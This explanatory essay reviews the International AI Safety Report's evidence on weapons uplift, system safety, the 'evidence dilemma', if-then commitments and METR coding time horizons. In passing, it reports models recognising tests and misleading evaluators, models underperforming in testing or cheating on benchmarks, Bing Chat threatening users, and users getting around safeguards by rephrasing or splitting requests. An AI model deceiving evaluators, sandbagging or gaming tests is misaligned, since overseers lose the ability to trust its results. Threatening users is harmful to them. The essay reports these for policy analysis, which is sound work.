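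The evidence on uplift was more mixed. In a study that Anthropic reported with its model Claude Opus 4, AI systems without the relevant safeguards helped people substantially more than internet access alone did on stand-in tasks for acquiring a weapon. Earlier studies had found a small effect or none, and their results were generally not statistically significant. Those studies were small, may have had unrepresentative participants, and used models that soon went out of date. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had helped fund a further study but had not published results when Bengio and colleagues finished writing. They concluded that AI could probably give substantially more help than the internet alone, but that larger studies were needed to confirm this.

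The finding that policymakers can use most readily is about the companies' decisions. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. It came about as follows:

1. The companies had set thresholds in their Frontier AI Safety Frameworks. OpenAI's "High" level, for instance, applies to models that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm.
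2. They tested their new models with methods such as written questions and stand-in tasks.
3. The results were too strong to dismiss and too indirect to settle the matter. Anthropic found no definitive evidence that Claude Opus 4 had reached the relevant threshold, but could not rule out that further testing would find some. OpenAI also lacked definitive evidence for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5-Thinking. At Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early-warning alert.
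4. The companies added safeguards as a precaution, including filters on users' requests and on the models' answers.
5. Bengio and colleagues read the companies' documents and reported the common pattern.

The evidence for what the companies decided is about as solid as any in the Report, because they published the decisions themselves. The finding is not an estimate of how likely an attack is. "Could not rule out" is also a much weaker claim than "showed", and the difference is easily lost when someone shortens the finding for a speech or briefing.

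The burden of proof also changed between the editions. OpenAI raised its assessment of o1 because it had evidence that the model helped experts. Developers adopted the 2025 safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices. Given the evaluation gap, they will probably be unable to rule this out for almost any sufficiently capable model. Further announcements of this kind are therefore less informative about the particular model than they sound, though they are still a good reason for caution.

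The International AI Safety Report leaves the overall level of risk open. Some experts think the need for equipment, controlled materials and complex procedures still stops most novices. Others are more worried that AI could help people who already have expertise work faster. Specialised biological AI tools add to the risk from chatbots. Of 375 such tools in one survey, 3% had any safeguards. Another study rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source, so anyone can download and run them without going through a commercial chatbot's filters.

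### Is safety a property of the model?

Many of the obstacles to a would-be attacker lie outside any AI model, in laboratories, suppliers and rules about materials. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology thinks AI safety research, including the Report, pays too little attention to this wider setting. He published his criticism, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, in February 2025, a week after the Report's first full edition.

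Dobbe works in the tradition of system safety, a branch of engineering that has dealt with hazards in software-based systems for decades. Its central idea is that safety is a property of the whole system, including the operators, their instructions, the organisation and the surroundings as well as the machine, so a model on its own is neither safe nor unsafe. Dobbe objected that the 2025 Report's glossary defined a system as AI models plus parts such as user interfaces and content filters, with no people in it, and defined safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs.

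Dobbe thinks this leads researchers to confuse safety with reliability. A facial recognition system can work reliably and still do grave harm if a government uses it to persecute a minority. Aviation weather forecasts are often wrong, but flying is safe because crews get updated measurements and train for sudden changes. Making models more reliable is worthwhile, but by his reasoning, nobody can judge from a model's reliability whether a hospital or power grid that uses it is safe.

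Dobbe also criticised the risk chapter because the writers did not explain how they had chosen their list of risks or whether it was complete. He argued that describing malfunctions as harm that users did not intend drew attention away from developers, who can foresee a malfunction once it is well known and ought to take responsibility for preventing it. He credited the writers with recognising the need for system safety approaches, but noted that this was missing from the executive summary.

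The 2026 Report partly addresses Dobbe's criticism. It now defines safety as an AI system being unlikely to cause harm, which is broader than avoiding harmful outputs. Its account of loss of control includes the deployment environment, meaning how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. The chapter on risk management practices lists system safety analysis among its methods and has a section on governance inside organisations, which covers who is responsible for which risk, protection for whistleblowers, and the incentives that leaders set. Dobbe informally reviewed this edition, and Shalaleh Rismani, who had written a paper with him on hazard analysis for AI, was one of the core writers. Their involvement may partly explain the changes, though the published text does not show who changed what.

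However, the organisations in that chapter are mostly AI developers. A table compares the safety frameworks of 12 of them, but there is nothing similar for the hospitals, banks and public agencies that use their products. The section on human autonomy mentions one practice for such users, "reliance drills", in which an employer checks whether staff trust an AI system too much. The glossary still describes an AI system as models plus technical components. Bengio's foreword gives no details of who took part in the consultation about the new scope or how the team weighed their answers, so Dobbe's question about the choice of risks remains largely unanswered.

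In the Report's chapter on societal resilience, Bengio and colleagues write that risks emerge from a model's interactions with people, institutions and other technologies. They group possible responses by whether they help a society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt afterwards. Against biological attacks, for example, the measures include screening DNA orders, detecting outbreaks early and stockpiling vaccines. One example from outside AI is Hurricane Sandy in 2012. New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights continued to run late because employees could not get to work by road or rail, a problem that inspecting the airports alone would not have revealed.

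Even so, the Report presents resilience as an additional layer for when technical safeguards fail. Dobbe wants to start instead from what would make a particular hospital or power grid safe, and derive the requirements for the model from that. A report on general-purpose AI can hardly do this, because the same model is used in thousands of different settings. Bengio and colleagues also found little concrete research on whether most resilience measures work for AI, so the chapter is mainly a list of ideas from other fields.

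Dobbe himself goes further, calling safe general-purpose AI "an oxymoron" and suggesting that many safety-critical services should use simpler, purpose-built systems instead. The 2026 Report does not give this advice, and the rule against recommendations would exclude it. But the Report does find that no combination of current methods makes general-purpose AI as reliable as critical domains require, which lends some support to his view. By Dobbe's own argument about weather forecasts, however, an unreliable component does not settle whether a service is safe. A health regulator would still need to check whether each hospital's staff have the time, training and authority to catch the model's mistakes.

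## What is the "evidence dilemma", and does it help anyone decide?

Policymakers often have to make decisions about AI before they know how serious a risk is, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. They may choose the wrong measures if they act early, but the harm may come while they wait for better evidence. For example, a health regulator who has to set rules for AI in hospitals this year cannot wait for a decade of data on how often staff catch its mistakes.

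### How the definition has changed

In the 2025 Report, Bengio wrote that early measures based on limited evidence "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary". Waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, or even make mitigation impossible if capabilities suddenly leapt ahead.

The 2026 Report describes the dilemma in slightly different words. Bengio and colleagues now write that acting early can be harmful as well as ineffective, and that governments may entrench a measure that doesn't work. They write that waiting leaves society "vulnerable", but their definitions no longer mention that mitigation could become impossible. The new wording gives a little more weight to the danger of bad regulation. This may be an accident of drafting, but someone arguing for caution rather than patience will find the 2025 version more useful.

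The dilemma has also become more prominent. It was one of several key findings in the 2025 Report, and the stated aim of the 2026 Report is to help policymakers navigate it. The UN Scientific Panel restated the dilemma in July 2026.

### Why general-purpose AI makes the dilemma acute

Some risks from AI grow very fast. Bengio gives the example of students cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. A school system that waited for a full year of data before changing its exams would have acted only after the problem had spread. He also points out that when evidence is incomplete, decision-makers may not know whether a risk has already arrived.

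Major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into practice, while the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, so a rule can go out of date before it has much effect. For example, some governments decide which models need extra scrutiny by how much computing power was used to train them. Bengio and colleagues note that developers have since found ways to improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers a question, which a training threshold does not capture. This is a fairly mild example of the risk a government takes by acting early.

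Evidence of harm also lags because tests before release don't reliably predict how AI systems behave in real use, and because developers keep much of what they know to themselves. They have little commercial reason to test longer or disclose more. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival, and many of the harms fall on other people. If someone uses an AI system to make a sexual image of a person without consent, the victim suffers most of the harm.

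Some of the missing evidence therefore already exists inside companies, and a government could obtain it through a disclosure rule without any scientific advance. Other evidence does not exist yet. Even developers often can't predict how the next generation of models will behave.

Finally, some decisions are hard to undo. ChatGPT had more than 100 million users within two months of its launch. OpenAI could at least change or withdraw it, but a developer that publishes a model's weights for download cannot recall the copies.

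### Collingridge's dilemma of control

The basic problem is much older than general-purpose AI. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy, called it the "dilemma of control" in *The social control of technology* (1980). He argued that people can easily change a technology early in its life but cannot yet foresee its social effects. By the time they can see the effects, the technology is so much a part of the economy and daily life that changing it is slow and expensive. For instance, people in a city that grew up around the car know the drawbacks well, but removing them would cost a fortune.

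*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that a technology's effects become visible as people deploy it and build their work around it, but this dependence also makes the technology hard to control. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) connects this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, with the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to change faster than the law. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, reviews the dilemma in light of current debates about responsible innovation.

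The evidence dilemma closely resembles Collingridge's, but Bengio and colleagues do not cite him for it. Their sources include David Guston's work on "anticipatory governance", which is about preparing institutions for a technology before its effects are clear, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell.

The two dilemmas also differ in what waiting puts at risk. Collingridge worried that society would lose the power to change a technology. In the Report, the main risk of waiting is that people will suffer harm in the meantime, even if governments could still regulate afterwards. The 2026 Report treats entrenchment as a risk of acting early, because a bad regulation can become entrenched. Collingridge also assumed that a technology's effects would become clear as it stabilised. General-purpose AI may not stabilise for a long time, so by the time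 researchers understand one generation of models, companies may be selling the next.

Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer choices whose mistakes they could discover quickly and reverse easily, rather than rely on better prediction. By this standard, offering a model only through the developer's own servers is better than publishing its weights, whatever the model turns out to be capable of, and a law with a built-in review date is better than one without. This seems like good advice for AI, and it requires less foresight than most alternatives, but it doesn't help much if the first mistake is a catastrophe.

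### A worked illustration

A small calculation shows what the dilemma leaves open. The numbers are invented for illustration and do not come from the Report.

Suppose a government suspects that AI creates some risk, which is real with probability *p* = 0.1. Acting now costs *C* = 10 and removes the risk. If the government waits and the risk is real, there is a probability *r* = 0.2 that a harm of size *H* strikes before the evidence arrives. Otherwise the evidence arrives in time, and the government acts then at the same cost of 10. If the risk is not real, waiting costs nothing. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

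*p*[*rH* + (1 − *r*)*C*] = 0.8 + 0.02*H*.

The government could also pay 2 for monitoring, which brings the evidence sooner and halves *r* to 0.1. The expected cost of monitoring, including the 2, is 2.9 + 0.01*H*.

| Size of the harm (*H*) | Act now | Wait | Monitor | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 4.8 | 4.9 | Wait |
| 600 | 10 | 12.8 | 8.9 | Monitor |
| 1,000 | 10 | 20.8 | 12.9 | Act now |

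The government faces the evidence dilemma in every row, because it may waste 10 by acting and may suffer the harm by waiting. But each option is best in one row, so the government can't decide what to do just by knowing that it faces the dilemma. With these numbers, waiting gives the smallest loss if *H* is below 210, monitoring if it is between 210 and 710, and acting if it is above 710.

The answer is just as sensitive to the other guesses. Two experts who accept everything in the Report could still give opposite advice because they disagree about *p*. With *H* still at 600, an expert who thinks *p* is 0.01 would advise the government to wait, at a cost of about 1.3. An expert who thinks *p* is 0.2 would advise it to act, because monitoring would cost 15.8 and waiting 25.6.

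The Report's points about speed mostly concern *r*. If risks from AI tend to emerge in leaps, the harm is more likely to arrive before the evidence. Raising *r* to 0.5, again with *H* at 600, makes acting now the best option by a wide margin. So the Report contains information that should affect the decision, though it gives no values for any of these quantities.

The calculation also assumes that the government acts as soon as the evidence arrives, which governments often fail to do. If this one delayed until the harm occurred, monitoring at *H* = 600 would cost 62, which is 2 more than doing nothing.

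### Early warnings and if-then commitments

Bengio says companies and governments are developing some arrangements that "may reduce this dilemma". One is an early warning system, in which a developer tests its models for signs of a dangerous ability and sets the alarm below the dangerous level to leave time to prepare. Companies differ in how often they test and how large a margin they leave. In the illustration, a good early warning system lowers *r*. But the system depends on the quality of the tests, and a model that performs worse in testing than in real use may not set off the alarm.

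An if-then commitment addresses the problem of hesitation by having a developer promise to apply stated safeguards if a model reaches a stated capability threshold. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, if tests show that a model can meaningfully help novices create and use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, the developer will apply stronger security, access controls and real-time monitoring. To choose the threshold, the developer works out how a model could contribute to a severe harm and which capability would make that harm much more likely. After applying the safeguards, it assesses the remaining risk.

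Conditional commitments appeal mainly because people can agree on them without agreeing on when, or whether, the danger will arrive. Someone who thinks that AI will not help anyone build a weapon for 20 years gives up very little by promising to add safeguards when it does. If others expect it next year, they get a promise before the company has a finished product and a launch date to defend. The safeguards also impose little burden until a model needs them. Governments already use similar rules in areas such as disaster policy, where an agreed trigger leads to an agreed response.

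If-then commitments work best when a test gives a clear yes or no, which the tests for weapons risks in 2025 often did not. The developers added safeguards anyway, but another company could treat an equally unclear result as permission to go ahead. A good commitment therefore has to specify what happens when the tests are inconclusive, which may well be the most common case.

Companies also may not keep their commitments, most of which are voluntary, and there are no standardised external audits. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found uneven fulfilment of earlier voluntary commitments. They also report that there is no established way to check a developer's decision that the remaining risk is acceptable. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power can use explicit numerical limits on risk, but the AI frameworks typically have none. It is still hard to say whether the frameworks have made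 anyone much safer.

### Evidence of safety before release

A stricter approach is to require the developer to provide evidence that a model is safe before releasing it. An if-then commitment, by contrast, normally lets the developer carry on until a test reveals a problem.

Such evidence usually takes the form of a "safety case", a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a particular context. Researchers have studied how to write one for advanced AI, and some companies refer to safety cases in their frameworks. A recital in the EU's Code of Practice also allows for precaution.

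Researchers cannot yet give robust, quantitative assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. A regulator who insisted on them could block nearly every advanced model, including many that would have done no harm. If the regulator accepted much weaker arguments, the safety case that the company writes could become a formality. The regulator therefore still faces the dilemma when deciding how much evidence of safety is enough, and the Report doesn't answer that question.

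### The case against waiting for proof

The argument over standards of evidence became heated in 2024, when California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill requiring developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". That November, the publication Transformer noted a sudden increase in calls for "evidence-based policy" on AI, many of them from critics of the bill.

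Casper and colleagues think that such calls can do real damage. They do not object to evidence, but they argue that governments will systematically neglect certain risks if they demand too much of it before acting. The main reason is that the available evidence is not a fair sample of the truth:

- **Companies choose what to disclose.** In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes became aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had caused it.
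- **Some harms are much easier to measure than others.** Researchers can easily spot a model that insults an ethnic group. They find it harder to detect subtle differences in how the model describes people from different groups, which persist after developers have trained away the insults.
- **A record without accidents proves little.** The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful missions before the disaster of 1986, and this helped engineers to discount the warnings.
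- **Industry pays for and carries out much of the research.** Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023.

Casper and colleagues also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries spent decades arguing that the science was too uncertain to justify action. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped with the tobacco campaign, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

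The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but the two cases differ. The tobacco companies disputed a harm for which scientists already had strong evidence. Independent researchers disagree about some of the most serious AI risks, such as loss of control, and a person can ask for more evidence without working for the industry. Casper and colleagues partly accept this, since they caution against treating everyone who calls for evidence-based policy as one camp.

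### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their AI systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify postponing a ban, but they think it is a reason to bring in process rules sooner, because these produce the missing evidence.

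Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for such rules. Governments could make developers register their most advanced systems, assess the risks, let outsiders check the assessment, monitor how people use the systems and report serious incidents. They could also protect whistleblowers. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues counted that the EU had fully adopted nine of the 15 goals, while the UK had adopted only one, through its AI Security Institute.

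Without a duty to keep records, companies can leave evidence of danger unrecorded. Lawyers sometimes advise them not to write down a product's dangers, because an opponent could use the document in court. A company that looks for problems may therefore be worse off than one that doesn't. Casper and colleagues argue that mandatory documentation, together with scrutiny by the public and the courts, would reverse this incentive.

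They reply to two objections. The first is that the rules would burden developers. They answer that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most demanding measures, such as risk assessments. The second is that process rules would lead to stricter ones. They answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence should influence policy.

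The second reply is strong, but the first is less convincing for smaller companies, because a promise by three very rich developers doesn't show that everyone else could afford outside assessors. Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration "practically negligible", which is probably true of registration alone but less obviously true of 15 requirements together. If monitoring cost 8 instead of 2 in the illustration, it would no longer be the cheapest option in any row.

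By contrast, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors argued in 2024 that evidence of risks should meet a high standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues criticised the article's milestones as too vague to use, and objected that five of its authors had not disclosed their ties to companies that regulation might affect. In October 2024 the authors had added a general note about unlisted affiliations, without naming them.

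Bommasani and a larger group of co-authors published a much more specific proposal in July 2025. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require major developers to disclose more about their safety practices, and monitor harms once a product is in use. They also want legal protection for independent researchers, who often have to break through a model's safeguards to measure how easily someone could misuse it. Doing so usually violates the company's terms of service and could lead to a ban or a lawsuit.

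Bommasani's group and Casper's largely agree on these points. Both cite tobacco and fossil fuels as examples of how people can misuse a demand for evidence, and both want policy to speed up the production of evidence. They differ mainly in emphasis. Bommasani's group wants researchers to concentrate on "marginal risk", the extra danger AI poses compared with existing tools such as search engines. This sensibly avoids blaming AI for old problems. But as Casper and colleagues note, any forecast of future marginal risk is partly speculation, so a government that insisted on measuring it first could wait a long time.

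Bommasani's group also writes that future work should connect particular evidence to particular actions, perhaps through if-then rules. This is the hardest step, and until someone does it, a government could collect a lot of evidence and still not know when it had enough to act.

In the meantime, governments have begun to adopt process rules. Bengio and colleagues describe one such law, California's SB 53, which is narrower than SB 1047 and requires incident reporting and transparency about safety frameworks.

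### The case against early restrictions

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more worried about governments that act too soon. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they reject basing policy on the kind of calculation in the table above. An insurer can estimate the probability of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. Nobody has comparable data or rules for AI catastrophes, so estimates of their probability are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude.

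This is a good objection to anyone who would put a number on *p* and calculate the answer from it, since changing *p* was enough to reverse the result in the illustration. But a government still has to decide, because doing nothing is also a choice, and it makes sense only if the danger is small or slow enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think early restrictions could make things worse. If governments let only a few companies build powerful models, much of the economy will depend on those models, and one flaw could affect everyone. They compare this with the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. The illustration assumes that acting now removes the whole risk at a cost of 10. If acting now only halved the chance of an early disaster, its cost at *H* = 1,000 would rise to at least 20, and monitoring would have the lower cost.

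They also worry that regulation tends to set rigid categories. For example, a law might classify all AI in insurance as high-risk, although one system decides people's claims and another only turns scanned letters into text. They stress that such examples call for flexible rules and are not arguments against regulation. Separately, they object on principle to the state restricting people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

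They recommend making society more resilient instead. A government can, for example, improve the security of hospitals' computers without first settling how dangerous AI is. In the illustration, this reduces *H*. They also support transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and they call some of these measures "evidence-seeking policies".

Casper and colleagues would presumably answer that a process rule restricts very little, so most objections about freedom do not apply. The more serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor is that governments have built little of the resilience the two recommend. In their 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they call the record so far "underwhelming". They expect that AI may temporarily give cyberattackers an advantage over defenders, with schools,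 hospitals and power grids especially exposed. They also accept that good pre-release testing could give defenders more time.

They still think strict access controls would buy only a few months, because open-weight models follow closely behind the best closed ones. They point out that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software for fear of helping criminals. It later lifted the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. But a delay of a few months could be worth having if defenders used it well. The encryption example also shows a government reversing a mistake, so in Collingridge's terms the mistake was fairly correctable.

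### Where they still disagree

These critics disagree less than the labels suggest. Casper, Bommasani and Kapoor helped write both full editions of the Report, and Narayanan co-wrote both articles that Bommasani led. They all want governments to require more transparency and find out more about how AI causes harm.

The illustration suggests why this position is so popular. Suppose a government has no idea which of the three values of *H* is right and wants to avoid a large mistake. Always acting could turn out up to 5.2 worse than the best option, and always waiting up to 10.8 worse, but monitoring is never more than 2.9 worse. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend "robust" policies for much the same reason, since these remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

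This argument fails if the harm could be much larger. At *H* = 10,000, the expected loss is still 10 from acting, but 102.9 from monitoring and 200.8 from waiting. Someone who takes such a disaster seriously will want binding limits without waiting for more evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments should let speculative catastrophes dominate their decisions, and they point out that a calculation with an infinitely bad outcome can justify almost anything. More research on today's models will help with this disagreement but may not end it, because the disagreement is partly about how to treat dangers nobody has yet observed.

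The evidence dilemma is more useful for identifying what to find out than for justifying a decision. A regulator who cites it to support a ban still has to explain why the harm could be large, why it might arrive before the evidence, and why the ban would work. A regulator who cites it to support waiting has to explain how anyone would notice the danger in time and who would then act.

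## How well does the Report keep up with AI?

The 2026 Report came out on 3 February 2026 and uses evidence published before December 2025. A gap of about two months is short for a scientific assessment with over 100 contributors, but the newest evidence is now a year old, and AI can change a lot in that time. Anyone who quotes the Report in December 2026 needs to know which of its statements still hold.

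The 2025 Report was already falling out of date before it was published, so Bengio added a late note on OpenAI's o3 model. He wrote that o3 had done much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning, including one that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. He took this as a sign that progress might stay fast or even speed up, but noted that there was no public information on how o3 handled open-ended work. The note was honest and prompt, but it left readers to work out for themselves how the results changed the risk assessments.

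### The two Key Updates

*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, the title of Transformer's summary of the first Key Update, fairly describes the problem. The team publishes the Key Updates to address it.

The First Key Update, from October 2025, covers AI capabilities and what they imply for risk. Bengio and colleagues attribute much of that year's progress to a change of method. Developers had previously improved their models mainly by making them larger, but now got many of the biggest gains from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and from letting models use more computing power to work through problems in steps.

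| Test | Earlier result | Result in the First Key Update |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in over 100 subjects) | Under 5% | About 26% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | About 40% | Over 60% |
| Length of software task that AI completes half the time | 18 minutes | Over 2 hours |
| Simulated customer service | Not given | Under 40% |
| 175 tasks in a simulated software firm | Not given | 30% |
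| Open-ended web tasks, such as planning a trip | Not given | 12% |

The tests in the last three rows are much closer to ordinary work than those in the first three, and the scores are much lower. Some of the high scores may also be inflated. In one analysis, models reproduced up to 35% of the text of SWE-bench problems word for word, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other tests, which suggests they had seen the questions in training. Studies of real programmers had mixed results. In large workplace experiments, developers with AI tools completed 26% more tasks, but in another study, 16 experienced developers working on code they knew well took 19% longer with them.

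Bengio and colleagues report that an AI system in a US government competition found 77% of the flaws that organisers planted in software, and fixed 61%. Britain's cybersecurity agency thought it almost certain that AI would make cyberattacks more effective by 2027. But AI systems were still poor at carrying out a whole attack without human guidance, so the main near-term threat was people and AI working together.

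Most of this went into the 2026 Report, with some changes. In October 2025, "a small number of studies" had found models that recognised a test and misled the people running it. By February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that models "now regularly" identify tests as tests. The short section on AI companions grew into part of the new section on human autonomy. The 77% figure reappears in the executive summary as the share of vulnerabilities "present in real software", but the summary omits that the flaws were artificial. The headline figure for coding fell from over two hours to about half an hour because the team switched to a stricter success rate.

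The Second Key Update, from November 2025, covers technical safeguards and risk management. It describes advances in monitoring, training data selection and adversarial training, which exposes a model to attacks during training so that it learns to resist them. It also covers the spread of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks and the precautionary safeguards that three developers had added to new models. By then, governments and international organisations had adopted a small number of rules, mostly about transparency and risk assessment.

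The 2026 Report repeats these findings largely unchanged, and its section on risk management keeps the update's breadth. Bengio and colleagues add that harmful outputs have become harder to obtain, though users still sometimes get them by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps.

Both updates came out before the 2026 Report's cut-off, so they helped readers of the previous edition. No update to the 2026 Report has come out yet, though one would have been very useful this year.

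### Can coding agents do half an hour's work?

The 2026 Report lists as a key development that AI agents can "reliably complete" some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. The figure is based on research by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR pays skilled people to do a large set of tasks and records how long they take. It then estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes successfully half the time, or 80% of the time. The time horizon measures task difficulty by how long a person would take, and the model itself may need only a few minutes.

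Two of the Report's figures, just over two hours at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, match METR's results for GPT-5, which *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. "Reliably" in the Report therefore means four times out of five. Elsewhere, Bengio and colleagues accept that this success rate is probably too low for many unsupervised professional uses.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found for METR that public models had reached a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours by November 2026. The matching figure for GPT-5 is 2 hours 17 minutes, not the half hour, so the improvement is about twelvefold. This comparison is rough because METR measured the 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

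| Date | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models | Up to 27 hours, on new tasks |

The two middle rows are from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR. The five-hour result was already the best on 14 January, three weeks before the Report came out. The Report's 50% figure was less than half of that.

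Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that the strongest newer models had no published time horizon at 80% success as of October, partly because some were beyond the test's range or cheated on it. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons has stayed the same as for GPT-5, 27 hours at 50% corresponds to about five hours at 80%. This is a guess, but it would put the best models at roughly ten times the Report's half hour on tests of this kind.

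The Report's projection was too slow as well. Bengio and colleagues assumed that AI's time horizon on software tasks would keep doubling every seven months, the average since 2019. They expected AI to complete software projects lasting several hours, with 80% success, by 2027 or 2028. Starting from GPT-5's result, that rate would have produced a 50% horizon (the length of task AI completes half the time) of about 10 hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post about METR's revised estimates from early 2026, gives the same rate, up from about threefold a year before 2024. So the acceleration had begun well before the Report's cut-off, although Cotra thought in January that the data were still ambiguous.

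Her forecast is a useful check on how much anyone could have known. In January she guessed that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours and she thought she had been far too cautious. The horizon was 27 hours in November, so her January guess looks rather good, allowing for the new tasks.

#### How much the numbers mean

The exact horizons are uncertain. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in the human times, if it were as large as the normal variation between people, would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. The 27-hour estimate could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

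Gains in task length that look equal can also represent very different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while longer tasks became steadily harder. The Report's rise from under 10 minutes to half an hour falls almost entirely within that 2-to-30-minute range, so a fairly small gain in ability could have produced it. The later rise to many hours probably reflects a larger gain in ability.

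METR's tasks also differ from most jobs because they are self-contained and have clear instructions, while real work usually depends on earlier conversations or familiarity with the code. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* recommends reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project might do it much faster. METR's November update included tasks that need more judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

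The strongest challenge to the long horizons concerns work inside the AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's recorded horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The other ratios he gives imply recorded horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

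If that is right, the Report's half hour is out of date for tests and slightly too high for everyday work. Naam's comparison has weaknesses, some of which he discusses himself. His METR figures are partly extrapolated from another index, and he had little data from Anthropic, which may be ahead. Some of the real tasks may also have been impossible. If more than a fifth of the requests in a company's records were impossible, no model could reach an 80% success rate. Still, a gap this large is unlikely to be all error. A regulator who wants to say what coding agents can do should give the number of hours, the success rate and the kind of task.

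### Which of the four futures is arriving?

The 2026 Report includes four scenarios that the OECD developed for AI in 2030. Bengio and colleagues call all four plausible and report little agreement among experts about which is most likely.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | How it happens | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help | Methods reach their limits, or money or computing power runs short | The speed of airliners after 1960 |
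| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can correct its errors but is poor at learning new skills | Existing methods bring smaller gains and investors become cautious | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that does month-long digital tasks under broad direction | Larger training runs and new algorithms keep working | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at mental work, though robots mostly still lag | Breakthroughs, plus growing help from AI in developing AI | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

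The forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects predictions from specialists and from people with a strong forecasting record. Experts gave a 50% chance that AI would score 55% by 2027, and 75% by 2030, on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that, in the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among AI specialists and 8% among general forecasters. Forecasters raised their estimates to 18% when they assumed that AI was outperforming people on month-long research projects.

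Mathematics has moved fastest against expectations, and forecasts of scores on undergraduate problems now seem modest. According to the 2026 Report, most experts agreed that AI could not solve problems that require "novel insight". In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about distances between points that Paul Erdős posed in 1946, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder. By early December, 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been resolved within six months in a wave of results driven by AI, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* by the LessWrong user djbinder.

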